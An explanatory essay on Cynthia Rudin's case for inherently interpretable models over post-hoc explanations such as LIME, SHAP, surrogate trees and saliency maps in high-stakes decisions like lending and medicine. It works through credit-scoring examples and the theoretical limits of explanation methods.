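# The case for inherently interpretable models over post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions

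## What are interpretable models and post-hoc explanations?

Inherently interpretable models are predictive models that their makers restrict in form so that people can follow how each prediction is made. Post-hoc explanations are accounts of how a black box model behaves, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complicated, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. The choice between the two approaches matters most in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect someone's liberty, health, money or safety. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such decisions should rest on interpretable models and not on explained black boxes.

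A predictive model is a function that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, often a probability. An algorithm finds the function by training, which means searching many candidate functions for one that fits past cases with known outcomes. For example, in 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model of loan default, as described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The data cover 10,459 people, with 23 numerical facts from each credit history, according to *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021). Data like these, in which each column has its own meaning, are called structured data, unlike pixels or raw text.

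An invented applicant whose record would fit into that table has 20 accounts, 18 of them satisfactory. The accounts are five years old on average. She has never paid late on 90 percent of them, and her last late payment was 20 months ago. Six of her revolving accounts, such as credit cards, carry a balance, and she owes 65 percent of their combined limit. Lenders have checked her file twice in the past six months, most recently this month. Her file also contains an external risk estimate of 68, where higher is safer. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 percent.

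### Three models that a person can follow

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) prints two approval rules that an algorithm learned from the FICO data, and which predict repayment correctly 71 percent of the time. With a default at the end they make a list of three:

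1. If the applicant owes at most 60 percent of her revolving limit, has never paid late on more than 85 percent of her accounts, has accounts averaging more than 48 months old, and scores above 5 on a code for the past year's delinquencies (higher is better), approve.
2. Otherwise, if she owes at most 40 percent of her revolving limit and her last credit inquiry was more than 24 months ago, approve.
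3. Otherwise, refuse.

The applicant has made no late payments in the past year, so she fails only one condition of the first rule, because her balances are at 65 percent. She fails both conditions of the second rule, so the third applies and the bank refuses her. She can check this herself and see that paying her balances down to 60 percent would reverse the decision.

A scoring system adds up a few small whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained one with five items on the same data. An external risk estimate of 79 or below adds 3 points, and one of 70 or below adds 3 more. Having 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts adds 2, an inquiry this month adds 2, and a missing inquiry date subtracts 4. The applicant gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points, which the model's table converts into a 75.5 percent risk of default, compared with exactly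 50 percent for a total of 5 points.

A generalized additive model is more flexible. It has the form g(E[y]) = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), where E[y] is the predicted average outcome (here the probability of default) and g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. Each f depends on only one input, so anyone can plot every f as a curve and see the whole model (*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, 2025). In *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) fitted one to the FICO data in about three seconds. Its curves are step functions with 19 steps in total across 11 inputs. If three in ten of the applicant's accounts are instalment loans, her sum is calculated as follows.

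| Input | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.258 |
| External risk estimate | 68 | +0.624 |
| Average age of accounts | 60 months | +0.172 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 18 | +0.192 |
| Accounts never paid late | 90% | +0.265 |
| Time since last late payment | 20 months | +0.232 |
| Total accounts | 20 | 0 |
| Instalment loans among accounts | 30% | −0.231 |
| Time since last inquiry | 0 months | +0.364 |
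| Inquiries in six months | 2 | −0.276 |
| Share of revolving limit owed | 65% | −0.274 |
| Revolving accounts with a balance | 6 | −0.194 |
| Total | | +0.616 |

The formula e²ᶠ/(1 + e²ᶠ), with f the total, turns 0.616 into a probability of 77 percent.

All three models lead to a refusal, but for different reasons. Paying her balances down to 60 percent would satisfy the rule list. It wouldn't change her point score, which has no item for balances, or her risk in the additive model, which would not change until her balances reached 37 percent and would still be 70 percent then. An applicant who can follow the bank's model knows what the bank computed, but not whether an equally readable model would have suggested different changes.

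### A hundred trees and an explanation

Now suppose the bank uses an ensemble of trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs with a number at the end of each branch, and this kind of ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Liu and colleagues trained one on the FICO data to compare with their additive model, using 100 trees, each at most three tests deep. Each tree can hold up to seven tests, so the whole model can hold up to 700, and a single prediction is the sum of 100 numbers reached through as many as 300 tests. Each test is as simple as a condition in the rule list, but the model is hard to follow because there are so many tests and because the same 65 percent can raise the applicant's risk in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the tests around it.

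Suppose the ensemble also puts her above 50 percent and she asks why. Showing her 100 trees would not help, so the bank runs an explanation method and sends her a short list: high balances raised her risk most, then the recent inquiry, while the age of her accounts lowered it. The list resembles the table above, but unlike the table, which is the model's own calculation, it comes from a second procedure applied to the model afterwards.

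One kind of post-hoc explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to reproduce the black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. The bank could fit a small decision tree to the ensemble's predictions for thousands of past applicants and show her that tree.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time. It generates many variations on the applicant's record and runs them through the ensemble. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to her actual record, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

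*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a single prediction and an average one among the model's inputs. An input's share is the change it makes to the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, such as a patch of a chest X-ray. Rudin objects that the map doesn't show what the network did with those parts.

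A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Rudin gives the example of a borrower who was refused a loan but would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

SHAP-type shares always depend on a comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants near the pass mark, the delinquency accounted for the largest part of her shortfall. When she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on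 average, her revolving credit use accounted for the largest part. Her record and the model were the same in both comparisons, so the main reason given for a refusal is incomplete unless the bank also states whom the applicant was compared with.

Explanations can also be global, covering a model's behaviour as a whole, or local, covering a single prediction (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*). The bank's surrogate tree is global; LIME's linear model, SHAP's shares and the counterfactual are local. The distinction matters in practice because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, an input that matters across all applicants may not matter for this one, and the reverse. An interpretable model provides both kinds of explanation. The five-item score card describes the whole model, and the same card filled in for the applicant shows how the eight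 points were reached.

Fidelity and faithfulness both describe how well an explanation matches its model. Fidelity is how often the explanation's predictions agree with the model's. If the surrogate tree gives the same verdict as the ensemble for 90 applicants in 100, its fidelity is 90 percent. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires the explanation to reflect the computation the model performs. Suppose that people who owe a large share of their credit limit nearly always carry balances on many accounts, and that the ensemble tests only the share. A surrogate that tests only the number of accounts with balances could match almost every verdict and still give an applicant a reason that played no part in hers. Rudin notes that, in general, an explanation model that performs almost identically to the black box may use completely different features. An interpretable model needs no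 check for fidelity or faithfulness, because people read the model that makes the prediction.

### Why interpretability has no single definition

Rudin denies that any test can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. In her account, an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form", either so that it is useful to someone or so that it is consistent with what people know about the domain, and the right constraint varies with the domain. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a training algorithm that minimises prediction error plus a penalty for whatever makes the model hard to follow in the given field. The algorithm may also have to meet strict limits.

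For structured data, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning that the model uses few inputs, on the grounds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't help with photographs, since a classifier that used five pixels would be no easier to understand. Additivity keeps the effect of each input separate, so a reader can study one curve at a time. Monotonicity requires the prediction to move in one direction as an input rises, so that an extra missed payment, for example, can never improve a credit score. FICO wanted monotonicity in its challenge, and additive models can easily provide it, according to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. Liu and colleagues did not impose it on their additive model, but the steps for each input still all go in the same direction, apart from a code for missing data.

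Another kind of model justifies a prediction by pointing to similar past cases. Rudin and colleagues liken this to an estate agent who prices a house by comparing its roof and back yard with those of similar houses. An agent who worked like a saliency map would say only that the roof and yard determined the price.

These properties do not always occur together. A loan officer may find a very sparse model too crude to believe, and Rudin and colleagues concede that a sparser model is not always more interpretable. They suggest that a lender might prefer a larger model that combines several small ones, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default.

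Interpretability also comes in degrees. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. The third sense concerns whether anyone can prove how the training algorithm will behave. A person can work through the point score in their head and the additive model with a calculator. Model type is a weak guide to transparency, though. Lipton argued that a rule list with thousands of rules or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

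Decomposability also depends on whether the inputs are interpretable, and by that measure the loan models seem less decomposable than their layout suggests. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* describes each of the 23 FICO columns as individually interpretable. Yet six of the applicant's eight points, and the largest entry in her additive sum, come from the external risk estimate. That estimate is a prediction somebody else made, so she can follow all of the bank's arithmetic and still not know why her estimate is 68.

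A decade after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by the same three senses. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) illustrates degrees of interpretability by writing one model of loan default in four ways. The first is an equation that multiplies seven quantities raised to powers such as 1.92 and −1.77. The second is a verbal rule that considers only whether each quantity is high or low. The third is a scorecard that gives the seven conditions 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points and predicts default at 11 points or more. The fourth is a tally that predicts default when at least six of the seven conditions hold. The last three are easier to use than the equation, but the versions are not equivalent. If a borrower meets the two five-point conditions and a one-point condition, the scorecard predicts default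 because the total is 11, but the tally does not because only three conditions hold.

Researchers disagree about the vocabulary as well as the concept. Lipton treats post-hoc methods as one form of interpretability, whereas Rudin and colleagues insist that interpretable machine learning is not part of "explainable AI". From here on, "interpretable" describes a model that people can follow as it stands, and "explainable" describes a black box with a post-hoc explanation attached. "Fidelity" means that an explanation matches the model's outputs, and "faithfulness" means that it matches the computation behind them. Researchers sometimes swap these two terms. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near a case, which is fidelity in the sense used here. Hatherley and colleagues cite a definition of "high-fidelity" explanation that requires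 it to emulate how the system reached its result, which is faithfulness.

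## What does the argument claim, and where did it come from?

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, first made the case to a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a longer version in 2019. Neither text sets the reasoning out formally, but it comes down to five claims of fact, a norm and a conclusion:

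1. On structured data with meaningful columns, an interpretable model can usually predict about as well as a black box.
2. A post-hoc explanation does not reproduce what the black box computes, so some explanations are wrong.
3. Even a correct explanation often leaves out so much that it makes little sense.
4. People cannot easily combine a black box's prediction with facts that the model did not have.
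5. Complicated models with many inputs invite mistakes by the people who fill them in.
6. In a high-stakes decision, nobody should accept these defects when a model without them predicts equally well.
7. High-stakes decisions should therefore rest on interpretable models wherever accurate ones exist, and people should make a serious attempt to build one before they accept a black box.

Evidence can support or undermine the first five claims. The sixth is a judgement about what people owe one another, and Rudin supports it by pointing out that a prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

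The argument depends most on its claim about accuracy. As long as that claim holds, following the norm does not reduce accuracy. Where it fails, somebody has to weigh extra wrong predictions against the other defects, and Rudin gives no rule for this. She also states the claim in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, which a single good interpretable model would prove. The conclusion depends on the stronger form, that the difference in accuracy between complex and simple models is often insignificant on well-prepared structured data.

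Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that is simpler than its black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a reader cannot tell whether her case is one of them. This reasoning applies best to surrogate models, because a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of one applicant without approximating the whole model. Rudin also infers that people cannot trust the black box. That follows only if they trusted it because of the explanation, and a bank can also check its model against thousands of past loans.

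A high-fidelity explanation can still misrepresent how a model makes its predictions. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation that says people will be arrested because they are black could match the model's predictions well, even though the model never uses race. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

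The claim about outside facts applies to every black box, with or without an explanation. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. With a point score, she can see whether the seriousness of the crime already counts and adjust for it, but with a black box she has to guess. The claim about mistakes is about the number of inputs. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, draws on more than 130 factors, and one mistyped answer can change the result. An additive model with 130 curves would be just as vulnerable to typing errors, though its readers would have a better chance of tracing them.

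### Where the argument stops

The argument covers high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which means finding out why a model goes wrong. Rudin and colleagues kept the same scope in 2021. The argument does not cover film recommendations. Under it, analysts can still train a black box while exploring their data to see what level of accuracy is possible, then look for an interpretable model that reaches it.

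Rudin also grants that some high-stakes field might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered such a field in her own work. That is one researcher's experience, and it depends on how broadly she defines "interpretable". She wants to keep the definition broad, which makes it easier to find a model that meets it and so harder for a critic to find a counterexample.

### The power grid and the pneumonia ward

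Rudin came to interpretable models through her work with Con Edison, which supplies New York City with electricity. As she told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she first used a black box to look for weak points in the grid and ended up recommending repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out faults in both the models and the records. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. The large gains came from correcting the data between rounds. The project is good evidence that readable models help people improve their data, but weaker evidence that such models predict better, because a black box trained on the corrected records might have done about as well.

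Researchers on a medical project had run into a similar problem in the mid-1990s. They compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, and on one dataset they reached an AUC (the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later explained why the researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients.

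Another method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked the doctors about this rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also tend to seek help sooner, Caruana (2017) added. The rule correctly described what happened to patients who received that care, but using it to decide who should receive care would be dangerous, because a hospital might send people with asthma home.

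Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although they inferred this from the readable rule rather than observing it in the networks. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they worried about what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

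Two decades later the group returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 recorded facts about each, and fitted an additive model with ten pairwise terms. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time the researchers could see it on a plot and delete or redraw it. In the plots, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The original project had missed these patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two tree ensembles. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model achieved most of that improvement.

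Interpretability let people who already knew that asthma is dangerous notice the misleading pattern, but it did not stop any of these models from learning it. Unlike Rudin, the group accepted at the start of their paper that machine learning often requires a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. Rudin cites the group's additive models in her workshop paper, but not the asthma case. Her medical example is a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and she concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed that error.

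### A disputed word and a chart without data

By 2016 many researchers were promising interpretability, but Lipton complained that they often didn't say what they meant by it. Their reasons for wanting it varied and sometimes conflicted. Lipton grouped two meanings under the word, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Rudin presented these as competing policies and asked people to choose between them.

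The same year, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, invited bids for a four-year programme on explainable AI. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, in which deep learning often performs best but is the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. A day after the announcement, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) showed prospective bidders a chart plotting families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability.

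Rudin reprints a chart from the DARPA announcement as an example of "blind belief" in the trade-off. She objects that the chart doesn't come from data and that its axes have no units. It seems to compare several algorithms on one fixed dataset, whereas analysts on a real project interpret their first results and then improve the data. She also asks which algorithms the chart would include, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair.

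Gunning's slide labels explainability "notional", so DARPA did not present the picture as a measurement. The programme was also broader than Rudin's criticism suggests. DARPA asked for new interpretable models as well as methods for explaining black boxes, and cited a rule-list algorithm that Rudin had helped to develop. But it expected interpretable models to perform less well, and she disputes that expectation.

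### What changed between 2018 and 2019

The workshop paper lists four main problems with explaining black boxes, and the journal version lists five. The added problem, input errors, had been a side note on COMPAS. Rudin also distinguished complicated black boxes from secret ones and discussed counterfactual explanations, which some researchers had proposed as a way to inform people without revealing the model. For example, a refused borrower might qualify by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender should tell her the easier option, but it doesn't know which one that is, and she may misjudge it herself until she tries.

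Another addition to the argument relaxes the requirement that people be able to understand the whole model. A bank could refuse loans under any of several hundred conditions and show each rejected applicant only one that she met, such as having a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts. That condition would be enough to refuse her whatever else was in her file, so the explanation would be short and true even if the full model ran to several pages.

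Small changes in the training data can produce completely different decision trees, which critics consider a weakness. In 2018 Rudin believed this happens because many different models fit the data almost equally well, and she welcomed it because experts can then choose the tree that makes most sense to them. In 2019 she was more careful, calling her explanation a hypothesis and noting that other researchers don't share her view of the benefit.

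### Why black boxes persist

Rudin first cites profit to explain why companies and courts keep buying black boxes if interpretable models are just as accurate. A firm that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could do the same job with three published rules. The owner of a secret model also has a reason to make it complicated, because a model that is too simple could be reverse-engineered. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the profit motive.

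Effort is another reason. Constraints such as sparsity make training a much harder computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as interpretable in it. Many organisations have no analyst with these skills, and universities now train researchers in deep learning instead. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when liberty or health is at stake. Still, this is a real concession, because a hospital may have no means of finding an accurate interpretable model even if one exists.

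Many people also believe that black boxes uncover hidden patterns, but Rudin replies that a transparent model might uncover the same patterns and let people see them. She partly blames publishing habits for the belief. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, she argues, so researchers select favourable datasets and put less effort into tuning the methods they hope to beat. She offers this explanation as an insider and does not measure how much of black boxes' apparent advantage it accounts for.

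### The case as Rudin made it in 2026

In 2018, Rudin based her claim about accuracy mainly on experience, but she also offered a tentative theory. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and she called the collection of good ones the Rashomon set. She suggested including every model within, say, 5 percent of the best accuracy that boosted trees achieve. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She suspected that this happens often.

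By August 2026, theory had become the most prominent part of the argument. Rudin told Scallan that she had struggled to persuade people with experiments and had turned to mathematics because a proof is harder to dispute. She and her collaborators have since proved several results showing that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Noise makes it harder to tell from the data which of two models is better, so the complex model loses its advantage. She now also uses the Rashomon set for other purposes, such as finding a fair model among the accurate ones, or checking whether an input matters to every good model or only to some.

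Rudin applies the point about noise to loan decisions, criminal risk prediction and many problems in healthcare. In these fields, people with identical records often have different outcomes, and no model, however complex, can predict that difference from the records.

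## Do post-hoc explanations describe the model correctly?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations misreport black boxes because a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) formalized the second claim and proved that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity) and defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model over all inputs. If a much simpler explanation agreed with the model on every input, its short program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

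The theorem is sound, but it covers less than it seems to. It concerns the complexity of the function a model computes, however that function is written. A three-line rule can therefore explain an ensemble of 100 trees without error if both give the same output on every possible record, and Rudin would call such an ensemble interpretable. More importantly, many explanations aren't meant to approximate the whole model. A counterfactual makes a claim about only one record, and the bank can check that claim by running the ensemble once. "The bank refuses everyone with an external risk estimate below 60" covers many records and can also be exactly true. Both statements leave out nearly everything about the model, but that doesn't make them wrong. Rao also proves that an explanation limited to one region can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate there.

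For a partial explanation, then, what matters is whether it is true and whether it supports the conclusions that people draw from it.

### What 90 percent fidelity means for one applicant

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and a surrogate tree that agrees with its ensemble on 900 of them, which is the 90 percent fidelity that Rudin discusses. A refused applicant who has the tree can follow it on her own record. If she ends up at "approve", she knows that the tree is wrong about her. The bank can run the same check on everyone and withhold the tree's reasons from all 100 applicants on whom the tree and the ensemble disagree. Rudin's worry that readers can't spot the wrong explanations is better founded for decisions that the ensemble hasn't made yet. If the applicant uses the tree to predict the result of paying off a card, she has no decision from the ensemble to compare with the prediction.

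A surrogate's errors can also be concentrated in one group, which overall fidelity doesn't show. If the bank refuses 100 of its 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90 percent but is wrong about everyone who wants to know why they were refused. Fidelity among refused applicants would be more useful.

Even when a surrogate model makes the same predictions as the original, it may do so for different reasons. In Rudin's real example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the score varies nonlinearly with age, a linear model can't fully capture the effect of age, and its race term may pick up part of what is left, because race and age are correlated in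 the data. COMPAS might then not use race at all. This can't be confirmed because the COMPAS formula is secret, but the possibility is enough to undermine the inference from the linear model to COMPAS.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

SHAP doesn't replace the model with another one, and its shares always add up correctly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the share of input j in the prediction for a record x as:

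Φⱼ(x) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) ]

The number of inputs is d, and the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(J, x) is the model's average output when the inputs in J keep their values from x and the others vary as they do across the population. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

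The shares do not fully determine the model. For example, suppose the models f = x₁ × x₂ and g = −0.5 + 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ both use two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Record (x₁, x₂) | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

Both models have an average output of 0.25. For f, setting x₁ to 1 raises the average to 0.5, and then setting x₂ to 1 raises it to 1. So x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its share is the average of the two, 0.375. For g, setting x₁ to 1 raises the average to 0.625, so x₁ adds 0.375 in either position. By symmetry, x₂ has the same share as x₁ in each model. The two models therefore have the same prediction and explanation at (1, 1), even though their predictions differ on every other record.

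The difference could matter to an applicant. If the outputs are risk scores and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.2, a person at (1, 1) who changes one input to 0 gets the loan under f, because her score falls to 0. Under g it falls only to 0.25, and the bank refuses her again.

The shares still narrow down the possible models. Subtracting them from the prediction gives the average output, and because they are equal, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have the same output. Every model that fits must therefore output some number a on those two records and −2a on (0, 0), which leaves infinitely many candidates. A reader who also knows that the outputs are probabilities, and so can't be negative, can conclude that a is 0 and that the model is f.

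### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues built this dependence on prior knowledge into their definition of an informative explanation. They start with the models that the recipient considers possible. She can use the prediction to rule out every model that would have given a different one, and then use the explanation to rule out those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step also reduces, with a probability above zero, the number of different patterns of predictions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other records.

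Describing the model correctly is a minimal requirement for an explanation, but common methods fail to meet it when the class of possible models is rich. In the table below, a gradient explanation gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. An anchor gives a rule that the applicant's record satisfies, and the share of records satisfying that rule that get the same verdict as hers.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
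|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with bounded slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; additive models made of such trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
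| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous functions, if it is just some record with the opposite verdict | Trees up to a fixed depth; the other classes too, if it is the nearest such record |

The negative proofs rely on the fact that a very flexible model can change abruptly. Given any finite sample of other records, someone could alter the model in regions so small that they contain none of the sampled records, and so produce whatever explanation they liked without changing any prediction in the sample. More explanations don't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

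The results for anchors bear on Rudin's dilemma. A rule without exceptions gives people some information about even an arbitrarily deep tree, so a partial explanation can be both true and informative. A rule that holds for 90 percent of matching records doesn't exclude any outcome in a finite sample, because every record in the sample might be an exception. On this point, the theory supports Rudin's distrust of the 90 percent figure.

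The result for additive models shows that an explanation can be correct and still uninformative. For such a model, SHAP gives the height of each curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height, which is exactly what that input contributed. But if the curve can jump anywhere, you can't be certain of its height at the next value from its height at this one. A bank that publishes an additive model gives applicants the whole curve, which is a real advantage over sending them correct SHAP values.

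Günther and colleagues think local explanations can still help with exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little harm. Their definition of an informative explanation counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, although people often act on what is probable. It also doesn't measure how much an informative explanation tells anyone. For example, the bank's ensemble of 100 trees, each at most three tests deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 300 tests deep. If the bank disclosed that limit, SHAP would count as informative. But the proof relies on a sample of more than 2³⁰⁰ records, a number with 91 digits, so the formal guarantee would be of little use to an applicant.

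Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had studied the narrower and more practical question of whether someone can use an input's share to tell how changing that input would change the output. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input.

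"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" considers methods, such as SHAP, that assign each input a share of a prediction. It proved that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, an input's share can take any value regardless of how the model behaves near the record being explained, because the share also depends on the model's behaviour further away. A test of the model's behaviour near the record that uses only the share therefore can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, raising an input with a positive share may not raise the output, and the model may still use an input whose share is zero.

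A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, but explanation methods might work better on trained models than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changing one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the input. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, probably because they measure how the model behaves near the record being explained, but they were near chance on images.

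As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. In one example, the user asks whether a 5 percent change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Post-hoc analysis can therefore answer narrow questions reliably. A bank or a regulator could run this many tests, but a rejected applicant seldom has access to the model.

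### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

An early experiment on image networks tested a more basic property, whether saliency maps depend at all on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

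Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark regions. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. Rudin gives a similar example, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog are almost identical. She complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

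Later work cast doubt on the test's results for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well, because any change in the map improves the score. They also showed that a network's lower layers still work after its upper layers are scrambled, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, which had passed the original test.

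Scrambling a network is therefore a poor way to rank explanation methods. Still, a convincing map does not show that an explanation describes the network correctly, since an edge detector can produce one without using the network at all.

More recently, *Signal or noise?* tested the consistency of attribution maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. The networks were trained on the same data for the same task and all performed well, but they started from different random numbers. Their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map may still describe its own network correctly, because the networks may have learned different ways to reach the same answer. But a cardiologist who uses a map to learn which part of the heartbeat matters will get an answer that depends partly on chance. The maps are also vague. If one highlights the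 T-wave, a bump in the trace, the network may be using the wave's height, its shape or the interval that it ends.

### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

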